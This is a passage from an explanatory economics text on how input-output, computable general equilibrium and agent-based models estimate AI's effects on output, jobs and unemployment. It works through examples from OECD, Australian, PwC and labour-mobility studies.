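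Imports reduce the effect much further. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2bn, two thirds for IT equipment and one third for property and power infrastructure. If the invented economy built one in a year and made everything itself, the project would need 8,200 × 10.5, or about 86,000, workers for that year. If it imported 90% of the equipment and 10% of the rest, about $3bn would go to domestic firms, and the project would need 32,000 workers.

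These import shares come from Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), which assumes that imports account for 75% of US data-centre spending overall. Trade data suggest that the true share could be even higher. In the third quarter of 2026, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from measured GDP growth as AI-related investment added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

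The 32,000 is also a gross figure, which includes everyone who works on the project or supplies it, even those who would otherwise have had other jobs. The net figure is the change in total employment. It could be close to 32,000 if the campus is built just after AI has put 300,000 people out of work and they have the right skills, but it is close to zero if everyone already has a job, because the builders then have to come from other sites.

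Furman uses a Federal Reserve model of 284 equations to estimate the net effect of data-centre spending on the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. In the simulation, the increase raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Imports account for most of the gap between 1.3% and 0.3%. The simulation also includes the Federal Reserve's response. Because the economy was already near full employment, the extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which discourages other building. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13%, although higher rates may not explain all of the fall.

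Furman's figures cover spending on the buildings and equipment, but not any productivity gains from using them. The rise in share prices that accompanied the boom brings the total effect on GDP to about 0.6%. An input-output table contains neither interest rates nor share prices, so a multiplier calculated from it misses the largest domestic offset and half of the gain.

Multipliers also assume constant prices. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for products that go directly into data centres, such as memory chips. When suppliers are short of capacity, some of the spending goes to higher prices instead of more production and jobs.

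### When the coefficients change

Fixed coefficients are the method's weakest assumption for forecasting the effects of AI, because firms can use AI to replace services they used to buy. If the other industries in the invented economy replaced a quarter of their business services this way, at negligible cost, the coefficient would fall from 0.20 to 0.15. With the same final demand, the output of business services would fall from $200bn to $176bn, and total job losses would rise from 300,000 to 441,000. Lower prices could instead lead firms to buy more services, which a fixed coefficient also leaves out.

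Some early evidence suggests that coefficients do change. In *How Artificial Intelligence Innovation Reshapes China's Production Network and Trade Structure*, Yang and Wang (2026) combine patent data with input-output tables for 2007 to 2021. They find that industries making more use of AI inventions needed fewer inputs per unit of output. However, patents are an indirect measure of what firms do, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

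Economists can revise coefficients by hand, as Leontief and Duchin did, but they often have to start from old tables. *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori, 1987) points out that Leontief and Duchin relied on tables for 1967, 1972 and 1977. Compiling a table takes years because statisticians have to reconcile the purchases of every industry. The paper adds that a coefficient describes the average technology in an industry. If a few firms automate nearly everything and the rest do nothing, the average barely changes, so forecasters have little warning of what will happen when the others automate too.

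Even a recent table would not show AI separately, because the US national accounts have no line for it, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Both work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts. Firms may get AI free or as part of other software, and the companies that produce it also sell many other things. An economist therefore cannot calculate how much AI an industry buys per unit of output, though this would be possible for steel or electricity.

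Highfill and Samuels instead compared how industries changed after 2021 in sectors where many firms reported using AI in 2022 and in other sectors. In the sectors that used AI most, annual total factor productivity growth rose by about 2 percentage points relative to the others. Labour and purchases from other industries both contributed less to output growth. When they chose the sectors by AI use in 2018, only the smaller contribution from labour remained statistically significant among these results.

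An effect of 2 points a year is too large to attribute to AI in 2022 and 2023. Only 5.2% of companies reported using it in 2022, and almost a quarter did not know whether they did. The sectors that used it most included information, real estate and professional services, and the pandemic and its aftermath affected these differently from farming or construction. Highfill and Samuels call the results preliminary. They recommend that statisticians ask the same survey questions every year, cover industries in more detail, and agree on definitions that separate producing AI from using it.

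## Equilibrium models built on input-output tables

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model starts from an input-output table and adds the reactions to prices that the basic input-output model leaves out. Firms choose the cheapest mix of labour and capital, households buy more of what has become cheaper, and workers move between industries. Wages and prices adjust until every market clears, meaning that buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer.

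The standard version assumes that the labour market clears too, so everyone who wants a job has one before and after the shock. Economists use the model to estimate where people end up working, what they earn and how much the economy produces.

### Solving a model in steps

For the invented economy, the calculation has four steps:

1. **Base-year table.** The economist treats the table as a picture of an economy in equilibrium and sets every price to 1. The table then gives all the shares, such as the third of final spending that goes on business services.
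2. **Elasticities.** The table records what people bought at one set of prices, not how they would respond to others. Economists usually take the elasticities of substitution from other studies. Here the elasticity between labour and capital is 0.5, so if wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 0.5% less labour per unit of capital. Final buyers have an elasticity of 1, which means they spend fixed shares of their income on the two products. Firms buy one another's products in fixed proportions.
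3. **Shock.** AI cuts the labour needed per unit of business services by 25%.
4. **New equilibrium.** A computer searches for the wages and prices at which all markets clear again.

If wages did not change relative to the cost of capital, firms would employ only 2.94 million workers, even after buyers spent the money they saved from lower prices. Wages therefore fall by 9.5% relative to the cost of capital, and firms hire the remaining 59,000 people.

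The economist also has to decide what stays fixed, a choice known as the closure. The table shows the results under two closures, one in which the country has only its existing buildings and machines, and one in which investors add more until the return on capital is back to its old level.

| | Capital fixed | Capital grows |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +6.6% | +11.2% |
| Wages, after allowing for prices | +2.3% | +11.5% |
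| Return on each unit of capital | +13.1% | 0% |
| Labour share (60% before) | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Workers in business services (1.2 million before) | 1.08 million | 1.07 million |

About 120,000 people change industry under either closure. But the choice of closure determines whether workers gain a little or a lot, so a CGE model's wage forecast means little unless the reader knows what its author assumed about capital.

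### The Baumol effect worked out

Equilibrium models can also show how the Baumol effect arises. In the simplified economy with labour as its only input, business services employ 40% of workers. Suppose AI doubles productivity in business services every ten years but doesn't change it in other industries, and the elasticity of substitution between business services and other output is 0.5.

After ten years, business services cost half as much relative to other products. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as much of them relative to other products. The quantity rises by less than the price falls, so the industry's share of spending shrinks. If A is the rise in its relative productivity and σ the elasticity, then

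spending on services / spending on the rest = (40/60) × A^(σ−1)

With A = 2 and σ = 0.5 the ratio is 0.47, and the share falls from 40% to 32%. Workers follow the spending, and each later doubling applies to a smaller part of the economy:

| Decade | Workers in business services at the start | Growth of the whole economy, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 32% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 1.5% |
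| 4 | 19% | 1.2% |

With an elasticity of 1, the share would stay at 40% and growth at 2.8% a year. If the elasticity were above 1, buyers would switch towards services so readily that growth would speed up.

Filippucci and colleagues show that a government would worsen the drag by keeping workers in the fast-improving industry. If nobody can leave business services in the first decade, the industry's output doubles, but it has to cut its relative price to a quarter to sell it all. Its share of spending drops to 25% instead of 32%, and the economy grows by 25% over the decade instead of 28%, because people value the extra services less than the other things those workers could have made.

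This happened with computers in the United States. The slides that accompany *Miracle or Myth?* show TFP in computer and electronics manufacturing rising by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

### The OECD estimates

Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, economists at the OECD, have built the best-known series of multi-industry estimates for AI. They begin much as Acemoglu does, but calculate a separate gain for every industry:

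productivity gain = gain on exposed tasks × share of tasks exposed × share of firms adopting AI

The 2024 version uses a 30% gain on exposed tasks and an adoption rate of 23% or 40% after ten years. With 40% adoption, an industry with half of its tasks exposed would gain 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%. The paper then puts the industry gains into an equilibrium model calibrated to input-output tables, with elasticities from the literature.

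The main range of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of annual TFP growth comes almost entirely from the first stage. The low figure combines 23% adoption with the 2023 exposure scores, and the high one combines 40% adoption with scores that allow for added software. The equilibrium model matters more when gains are uneven. In one scenario in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), productivity doubles in the few most exposed industries, demand responds very little to prices, and neither workers nor capital can move. The Baumol effect then removes a third of the total gain. The effect disappears when they instead assume that AI is combined with robots, so that manual work also benefits.

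The Baumol effect would probably take away at most about a third of the productivity gains over ten years, since the scenario behind that estimate combines three unfavourable assumptions. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, cover 65 US industries and find that the effect stays small if demand is responsive enough or if workers and capital can move freely.

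The 2026 paper also raises the top of the range to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year, and faster assumed adoption seems to account for much of the increase. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) had already extended the estimates to the G7 countries, with slow, medium and fast adoption, and found 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth in the most exposed ones. They multiply TFP growth by 1.5 to get labour productivity growth, so their 1.3 points is also about 0.9 points of TFP growth. Their medium scenario for Canada has 49% adoption after a decade, which is above the high case of 2024.

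Other economists using the same approach get different totals from the same kind of inputs. Kuusi (2025) estimates in *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* that AI would add 0.14 percentage points a year to Finland's GDP growth with adoption assumptions similar to Acemoglu's, and 0.44 points with more extensive adoption. In Kuusi's model, firms invest more in response to AI, so labour productivity rises 1.75 to 1.94 times as much as TFP. Kuusi also expects AI to ease the Baumol effect, because generative AI helps most in services, where productivity has grown more slowly than in the rest of the economy in recent decades.

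### Adding trade

AI use abroad can benefit a country by making its imports cheaper, or harm it by helping foreign competitors undercut its exports. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) models both effects with linked input-output tables for 76 economies. It measures real income per head, which, unlike GDP, counts the gain when a country's imports become cheaper relative to its exports.

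In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per head, depending on the country. The United States is near the top of that range, along with countries such as Switzerland and Britain that specialise in finance and other knowledge-intensive services. In the Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD, trade accounts for up to half of the gain.

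One simulation tests whether a country could rely on imports alone by having every other country adopt AI. The country without AI gets cheaper imports, but its exports also face cheaper foreign competition, and its real income may hardly rise. Exporters of knowledge-intensive services lose the most competitiveness.

Their tables date from 2019, before the pandemic and the recent rise in trade barriers. They also leave out the production of AI itself, on the assumption that competition will pass AI's benefits on to users through low prices. If a few AI companies could keep prices high, more of the gain would go to the countries where their owners live.

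### Which occupations lose in the Australian model

The OECD models contain industries but not occupations. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, a working paper from the Centre of Policy Studies in Melbourne, model 45 Australian industries and 97 occupations. Each occupation consists of many tasks, and a firm has each task done by a person, by a person with AI, or by equipment with AI, whichever is cheapest at current wages and prices. The model therefore calculates how much work AI takes over, whereas adoption is an assumption in the OECD models.

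Lennox and Dixon compare the economy with and without generative AI in the long run, which they take as about two decades. GDP is 29.8% higher with AI. Only about 10 percentage points of this come directly from more productive tasks, and nearly all the rest comes from extra buildings and equipment. Because that capital has to be paid for and replaced, investment rises from 34.5% to 40.7% of GDP, and consumption is only 16.2% higher. The labour share falls from 60.0% to 52.4%.

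People do 46.7% of tasks with AI's help in the new equilibrium, and equipment does 9.1% without them. The number of jobs in each group of occupations changes much less, in a workforce of 17.3 million:

| Occupations | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Clerical and administrative | −187,000 |
| Professionals | −78,000 |
| Sales | −23,000 |
| Community and personal services | −4,000 |
| Managers | +42,000 |
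| Labourers | +52,000 |
| Machine operators and drivers | +75,000 |
| Technicians and trades | +124,000 |

The worst-affected occupation shrinks by 22%, and the fastest-growing one grows by 13%. These changes are moderate by past standards. In the decade to 2024, employment fell by more than 15% in seven Australian occupations and grew by more than 50% in 21. Real wages rise in almost every occupation. The model assumes a fixed number of workers who all find jobs, so the job losses in the table must equal the gains.

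The most useful result concerns what the forecast depends on. Lennox and Dixon assume that AI's effect on productivity, ψ, varies from task to task within an occupation according to

share of tasks with ψ below x = exp[−(κ/x)^α]

They set κ so that the share of tasks AI could improve matches the occupation's exposure score. The score provides no information about α, which governs how unevenly the gains are spread across tasks. When α is low, AI helps enormously with some tasks. In an occupation where AI could help with 64% of tasks, about the Australian average, it would at least double productivity on 12% of tasks if α is 3, on 3% if α is 5, and on fewer than 1% if α is 7. These figures ignore the cost of AI and the option of full automation.

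Lennox and Dixon use 5 for their main result and admit that there is little evidence for any particular value. Lowering it from 7 to 3 more than doubles the gain in GDP, which ranges from 18.3% to 45.9% across all their variations. Raising the elasticities between tasks and between labour and capital from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the gain by only 2.6 percentage points.

This is a reason to put less effort into refining elasticities and more into measuring how AI's savings differ between tasks, which averages from a few workplace experiments do not show. But the finding may not hold for every kind of shock. Exposure in the Australian data is spread fairly evenly across industries, so Lennox and Dixon find only a modest Baumol effect. If AI transformed only a few industries, buyers' willingness to substitute would matter much more, as it does in the OECD scenario with concentrated gains.

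### PwC's $15.7 trillion

A CGE model's headline figure can depend heavily on its inputs. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) estimated that AI could make world GDP up to 14%, or $15.7 trillion, higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. PwC used a CGE model of the world economy, with estimates of how fast firms would adopt AI, how much it would raise productivity, and how much it would improve products for consumers as inputs.

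Consumers account for 58% of the 2030 gain, or $9.1 trillion. To estimate this share, PwC's experts and the German research organisation Fraunhofer scored products on how much AI could improve their quality, tailor them to the buyer or save the buyer's time. PwC then turned the scores into model inputs, and found the effect of quality hardest to quantify because there was little research to draw on.

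In PwC's three checks, the gain fell to $11.2 trillion if AI reached the same level of adoption ten years later, to $14.2 trillion if take-up was later but steeper, and to $15.2 trillion if the quality effect was 35% smaller. PwC did not test a case in which AI saves much less labour than expected, so the $11.2 trillion it called the minimum is only the lowest of four closely related cases. Since AI's effects on the US economy as a whole were still small in mid-2026, most of PwC's gain would have to arrive in the last few years before 2030.

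### When automation changes who buys from whom

Most of these models let prices change but keep much of the structure of the original table. Lennox and Dixon, for instance, fix the proportions in which firms buy ordinary inputs, although spending on AI services can grow. *How Automation that Substitutes for Labor Affects Production Networks* (Jackson and Kanik, 2019) is a theoretical study of how automation changes that structure. A firm that replaces employees with bought-in technology depends on a supplier for work it used to do itself. As automation spreads, the network of purchases becomes denser, and the producers of automation and their suppliers become more central to the economy.

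Suppose the other industries in the invented economy replace some staff with AI bought from business services at the same cost. Their technical coefficient for business services rises from 0.20 to 0.25. With final demand unchanged, the output of business services grows from $200bn to $224bn, or from 67% to 75% of GDP. The switch itself makes nothing cheaper, but by Hulten's theorem it raises the value of every later 1% improvement in business services from 0.67% to 0.75% of GDP. This is one way the growth effects of automation can emerge gradually, as Jackson and Kanik find they do. A forecaster who used the old table would underestimate the later gains.

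The evidence on whether AI is having this effect is thin, and Yang and Wang's Chinese data pointed the other way.

### How far to trust the results

The main argument for CGE models is that they rule out results that could not all happen together. Someone who forecasts each industry separately can easily end up with forecasts that require more workers than the country has, or more equipment than its savings can pay for. In the Australian model, investment has to come out of income, which is why consumption rises by little more than half as much as GDP. Imported machines have to be paid for with exports, and Australia has to accept lower prices to sell the extra exports. A forecaster who only adds up savings on tasks would miss both costs.

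Consistent figures, such as PwC's, can still rest on wrong inputs. Modellers usually take elasticities from studies of ordinary price changes in the past, and often apply one value very widely. Lennox and Dixon use the same elasticity between imported and domestic versions for every good, although they note that estimates vary considerably between products. The totals can also be sensitive to other borrowed numbers. In the model Kuusi uses, shifting one percentage point of income from labour to information technology raises Finnish growth from 1.8% to 3.1% a year, but Kuusi says there is limited evidence that such permanent shifts occur.

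The assumption of full adjustment is harder to defend for AI than for a small change in taxes or tariffs, which might require a few thousand people to find new jobs. The OECD economists hold the share of people in work constant, and Lennox and Dixon leave out unemployment altogether. Some CGE models, including Kuusi's and PwC's, calculate a path year by year, which shows how investment builds up. But a worker who loses a job in such a model typically has another one in the same period.

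In the invented economy, 120,000 people move from business services to other industries without any time out of work. If each needed a year to find the new job, they would lose a total of $7.2bn in wages, but every figure for the new equilibrium would be the same.

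## Agent-based models of workers changing jobs

In the equilibrium models, 120,000 people move from business services to other industries without becoming unemployed. To estimate how long such people might be out of work, economists can simulate the job search with an agent-based model. They write rules for individual workers and employers, choose a starting position for each, and have a computer apply the rules repeatedly. The unemployment rate is the share of simulated workers without a job.

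A rule can be as specific as "cut prices by 5% if stocks exceed the target", an example from Axtell and Farmer's *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*. In each time step, the computer updates every agent according to its rules and current situation, and the next step starts from the result. The model usually has no equation for the total.

Many rules involve chance, such as which of three applicants gets a job. A starting number, called the seed, determines the computer's sequence of random numbers, so the same seed always produces the same history. Researchers run a model with many seeds to see which results recur rather than arise by luck.

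### One time step in the occupational mobility model

*Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple model of the US labour market. Its agents are workers, each of whom has a job, or last had one, in one of 464 occupations. The occupations form a network, in which the strength of the link from one occupation to another depends on how often people made that move between 2010 and 2017, according to a US government survey.

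One time step represents 6.75 weeks in *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019), a preprint of the study that lists the model's settings. In each step:

1. In every occupation, 1.6% of workers lose or leave their jobs at random. If the occupation has more jobs than its target, firms also cut 16% of the excess.
2. Firms open vacancies equal to 1.2% of the occupation's workers. If the occupation has fewer jobs than its target, they also open vacancies for 16% of the shortfall.
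3. Everyone who was already unemployed applies for one job.
4. Each vacancy with applicants goes to one of them, picked at random. The other applicants stay unemployed, and vacancies without applicants stay open.

"Jobs" here means filled jobs plus vacancies, and the researchers set the target from outside the model. Suppose an occupation has 10,000 workers, 200 vacancies and a target of 9,700 jobs. It is 500 jobs over its target, so firms cut 0.16 × 500 = 80 jobs. Another 160 people leave at random, and 120 new vacancies open. The occupation therefore shrinks towards its target over several steps.

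The network matters in the third step. The chance that an unemployed person from occupation i applies for a job in occupation j is

vacancies(j) × link(i,j) / Σ vacancies(k) × link(i,k)

where the sum runs over all occupations. For example, an unemployed clerk might have these options:

| Occupation | Strength of link | Vacancies | Product | Chance of applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
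| Receptionist | 0.10 | 300 | 30 | 30% |
| Driver | 0.01 | 1,500 | 15 | 15% |

Most of the vacancies are for drivers, but the clerk will probably not apply for one, because clerks have rarely become drivers.

The fourth step leaves some people unemployed even when there are enough jobs. If 300 people apply at random for 300 similar vacancies, some vacancies attract several applicants and about 37% attract none. About 190 people are hired, and the other 110 try again in the next step.

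### Turning automation scores into targets

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues simulated automation using Frey and Osborne's automation scores, treating a score of 0.8 as an 80% loss of an occupation's hours. They acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification, and it makes the simulation a scenario rather than a forecast.

They also assumed that working hours fall equally for everyone, so that the total number of jobs stays the same. Suppose two occupations have 100 workers each, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Automation leaves 20% of the hours in the first and 80% in the second, so half of all hours remain. If everyone then works half as long, the remaining hours provide 40 jobs in the first occupation and 160 in the second, which become the new targets. In the simulation, the targets move from 2016 employment to these new levels over 30 years, with most of the change happening in about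 ten of those years.

### What happens to unemployment

The researchers ran the model twice, once with the observed links and once with equal links between all occupations, so that anyone could take any job:

| | Unemployment before | Unemployment at its peak | Long-term unemployment before | Long-term unemployment at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed links | 5.3% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
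| Anyone can take any job | 4.1% | 4.7% | 1.0% | about 1.0% |

Long-term unemployment here means more than 27 weeks. The total number of jobs never falls, so the increase comes entirely from people having to move between occupations. With the observed links, unemployment rises by 1.4 percentage points, more than twice as much as when anyone can take any job. Occupations with similar scores tend to be close together in the network, so for many people who lose their jobs, the occupations they could most easily move to are shrinking too. Randomly shuffling the scores among occupations gave results that supported this explanation.

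Occupations with the same score can fare differently. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both score about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers and falls by 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily into growing occupations. Childcare workers and electricians score below 0.2, yet their long-term unemployment rises because people from shrinking occupations compete for their jobs. For electricians, the preprint shows unemployment falling at first as vacancies open, then rising as the newcomers arrive. This harm to other occupations is a small example of an emergent effect, since no rule in the model makes automating one occupation harm another.

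Total unemployment barely changes when the model uses scores from Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, who rated how suitable each occupation's work is for machine learning. Their scores vary much less between occupations. In the example with two occupations, scores of 0.55 and 0.45 would give targets of 90 and 110 jobs, so only 10 people would have to move instead of 60. Even technology that halved the hours in every occupation would cause no extra unemployment in this model, because the model assumes that everyone shares the remaining work. This result is therefore not a reason to be reassured about AI.

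### What the model leaves out

The model has no wages, so employers cannot raise pay to fill a vacancy, and unemployed people cannot improve their chances by accepting less. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues left wages out partly because public data on vacancies in each occupation were not available. Higher pay in growing occupations would probably attract some people sooner, but a clerk would still need training to become an electrician.

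The assumption of constant total demand for labour matters more for AI. In the invented economy, the main question is whether the 300,000 jobs come back at all, and this model assumes that they do. The preprint also reports simulations in which total demand rises or falls by 5%. As expected, unemployment is lower when demand rises and higher when it falls, even in occupations with low automation scores.

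In the model, unemployment peaks higher if automation takes 20 years than if it takes 30. The researchers had no data on how quickly firms close the gap between actual and target jobs, so they chose 16% per step. Results were similar at half and at twice that speed, but much slower adjustment produced unemployment above 15%.

Recent data give the links themselves some support. Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, studied Americans who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024, within occupations highly exposed to AI. The odds of entering a declining occupation rather than a growing one were 5.2 times as high for people leaving occupations that the government expected to decline as for people leaving stable ones. As in the model, people tend to move between occupations with similar prospects, but the tendency is weaker than the odds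 ratio suggests. Of the people leaving declining occupations, about 38% went to another declining one and about 28% went to a growing one.

The model also assumes that people can move anywhere in the country for work. In *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil*, Berryman, Bücker and colleagues (2025) added 16 regions to the model and simulated faster productivity growth in farming or manufacturing. Demand for textile workers and clothing machinists in São Paulo falls by similar amounts, but unemployment rises only among the machinists, because demand also falls in many of the jobs they could most easily move to. These differences almost disappear if anyone can take any job anywhere. Occupation explains much more of the variation in unemployment than region does, although this is partly because the simulated productivity changes were the same in every region.

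AI could cause a different pattern of job losses across the network from the one in the Frey and Osborne simulation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that the most exposed groups of occupations, which include management, office work and business and finance, are at the centre of the US network. People in central occupations have more alternatives than most, but if those occupations shrink, people elsewhere lose some of their usual routes to better jobs.

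### AI systems as job applicants

The occupational mobility model represents automation only through its targets. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, instead simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people. A firm that buys software to fill a position counts as hiring an AI worker. The market has 300 people and 25 firms, which start with eight positions each. Each period has six steps:

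1. AI workers enter the market, starting in period 40.
2. Some existing jobs end.
3. Firms add positions that they expect to be profitable and cut positions that have stayed empty for six periods.
4. People and AI workers apply. People have to find an opening first and make about one application each, while every AI worker without a position makes five.
5. Firms screen the applicants and hire the cheapest adequate one. If a person and an AI worker cost the same, the person gets the job.
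6. Firms replace an employee with an AI worker if the saving over 12 periods is greater than the cost of dismissal.

Fofanah ran each version of the model with 30 seeds, with and without AI, and compared the two runs for each seed. The main version, in which AI costs 70% of the human wage, raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points. Fofanah then made AI more expensive:

| Cost of AI relative to the human wage | Rise in unemployment, percentage points | Fall in people employed | Dismissals per run | Positions |
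|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 12.2 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 20.9 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 22.4 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 27.7 | 0 | 277 |

In the model, AI displaces the most people when it is no cheaper than they are. Firms then dismiss nobody, because they would save nothing, but AI workers still take many of the openings, since they are always available and people are slow to find vacancies. Cutting AI workers' applications from five per period to one reduces the rise in unemployment only from 9.2 to 8.5 percentage points.

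Cheap AI displaces fewer people because it leads firms to expand. Each extra position brings in less revenue than the one before. If the wage is 1, a firm's twelfth position brings in 1.2 × √(8/12) = 0.98, so it is worth filling at a cost of 0.7 but not at a cost of 1. Firms have 250 positions on average without AI and 312 with cheap AI, and people get some of the new ones. Firms expand more when customers respond more strongly to lower prices. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points with the least responsive customers that Fofanah tried, and by an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero with the most responsive.

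Dismissals also reduce employment by more than the number of dismissed people who remain out of work. In the main version, firms dismiss about 22 people per run, and only about four of them are out of work at the end. But when dismissals are too expensive to be worthwhile, AI reduces the number of people employed by 5.0 instead of 12.2, a difference of about seven jobs. Fofanah attributes the larger effect to dismissed people competing again for openings that AI workers often win.

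Firms normally buy less of something when its price rises, but in this model AI's share of employment goes up slightly, from 35% to 38%, as its cost rises from 70% to 100% of the wage. Firms never run out of AI applicants, and they hire an adequate one at once instead of waiting for a person. This result is not good evidence that making AI more expensive, for example with a tax, would put people out of work. The simulation does show that AI could displace people just by being available immediately, even if it is not cheap.

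The size of the effects means little, and Fofanah says that the results "put no numbers on real markets". After AI arrives, about 32% of the simulated people are unemployed, which implies a rate of about 28% without it, far above the rate in any normal labour market. The margin of error around the 4.1-point increase (3.5 to 4.6) covers only variation from the random draws, not the chance that the model's rules are wrong.

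A model this small can show that an effect is possible and which assumptions it depends on. The occupational mobility model can support somewhat stronger conclusions, because its links come from observed job moves. Its most credible results are about which workers have few alternatives. Its unemployment rates are less reliable, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say the exact numbers change with the model's settings.

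### Feedback and thresholds

Neither model includes the effect of unemployment on spending. A rough calculation for the invented economy, using one equation for all unemployed people and no individual agents, shows why this could matter.

AI has put 300,000 people out of work, and firms open 60,000 jobs a quarter that these people can fill. If nothing else changes, the pool is empty after five quarters. But unemployed people spend less, so firms sell less and need fewer staff. If k is the number of openings lost per unemployed person, then

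unemployed next quarter = unemployed now − (60,000 − k × unemployed now)

The table shows the number of unemployed people for three values of k:

| Quarter | No effect on spending (k = 0) | One opening lost per 10 unemployed (k = 0.1) | One opening lost per 2.5 unemployed (k = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 240,000 | 270,000 | 360,000 |
| 2 | 180,000 | 237,000 | 444,000 |
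| 3 | 120,000 | 201,000 | 562,000 |
| 4 | 60,000 | 161,000 | 726,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 117,000 | 957,000 |

With the weaker feedback, the pool takes eight quarters to empty instead of five. With the stronger feedback, it never empties, because lower spending removes 120,000 jobs in the first quarter, twice as many as firms would have opened. Unemployment then rises and spending falls further.

The threshold between recovery and collapse is the point where lost spending removes as many openings as firms create. With 300,000 people unemployed, that happens when one opening is lost for every five of them. Recovery also depends on the size of the shock. If one opening is lost for every 2.5 unemployed people, the threshold is 60,000 / 0.4 = 150,000 people. A shock of 140,000 is over within nine quarters, whereas a shock of 160,000 grows to about 357,000 in the same time. A forecaster who had seen only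 shocks below the threshold would have no reason to expect unemployment to keep growing.

The slump is an emergent effect, since no firm intends it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses equations to study why firms might cause such a slump even if they could see it coming. In its illustrative example, a firm that replaces a worker earning $60,000 with AI saves $42,000 a year. The worker's lost spending costs the sector's firms $21,000 in sales, but if there are ten firms, the firm that automated loses only $2,100. Firms therefore automate nearly twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

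That example assumes the firms' owners spend none of their extra profit in the sector, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that some excess automation remains even when owners do. The sketch also leaves out owners' spending, unemployment benefits, savings and lower interest rates, all of which would weaken the feedback. The rise to 957,000 unemployed, almost a third of the workforce, is therefore not a realistic forecast.

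The sketch's equation includes the feedback directly, so anyone can calculate the threshold in advance. In an agent-based model, the feedback would come from particular households buying less from particular firms, and researchers would usually have to run the model many times to find a threshold. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues (2013) found one this way in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*. As the researchers varied how readily firms hire relative to how readily they fire, unemployment stayed low up to a certain point and then rose sharply. Close to that point, small random events could push the simulated economy from low unemployment to high and back. The researchers stress that their claims are about the models they studied and do not necessarily apply to real economies.

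## Agent-based models of whole economies

An agent-based model of a whole economy has to generate the total number of jobs, which the occupational mobility model takes as an input. Simulated households spend their wages at simulated firms, which hire or lay off workers depending on how much they sell, so the model includes the feedback between unemployment and spending.

### A simulated Austria

Poledna, Miess and colleagues built the best-known agent-based model of a whole economy, described in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023). It has one agent for every person and business in Austria, about 9 million people and 600,000 firms, according to Poledna and Kaniovski's *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-based model* (2026). It also has a government, a bank, a central bank and foreign trading partners.

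Almost all the numbers in the model come from official statistics. The census and business registers give the number of people and firms. Input-output tables give the technical coefficients of 62 industries and, combined with employment data, their output per worker. National accounts and government statistics give tax rates and the share of income that households spend. Each simulation starts with GDP and the size of each industry exactly matching the official figures for a chosen quarter.

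Each simulated quarter then has six steps:

1. **Expectations.** Firms and households predict growth and inflation from past values, using simple equations that they re-estimate as new data arrive.
2. **Plans.** Each firm adjusts its recent sales for expected growth to decide how much to produce. It sets its price according to expected inflation and its costs.
3. **Credit.** Firms that need money apply to the bank, which lends up to 60% of the value of a firm's capital and has to keep enough capital of its own.
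4. **Hiring.** Firms that need staff take turns, in random order, to pick from the applicants. Firms with too many workers lay some off.
5. **Production and sales.** Firms produce with fixed proportions of labour, capital and supplies. Customers choose firms at random, but are more likely to visit large or cheap ones.
6. **Accounts.** Everyone's income, savings and debts are brought up to date. A firm that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt.

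When a firm goes bankrupt, its workers and suppliers lose income, and its bank takes a loss that reduces how much it can lend to other firms, some of which may fail in turn. To make a forecast, Poledna and colleagues simulate up to 12 quarters, repeat this 500 times with different random numbers, and average the results.

### The Austrian forecast test

They compared these forecasts with those of a VAR and of a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a type that central banks commonly use. In a DSGE model, households and firms plan ahead as well as they can, usually with a correct understanding of how the economy works, while random shocks disturb it. Most DSGE models use one typical household to represent all households.

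The test used 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019. The table shows the percentage by which the agent-based model's typical error was smaller than the VAR's. A negative number means the agent-based model's error was larger.

| | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −13 | 26 | 49 |
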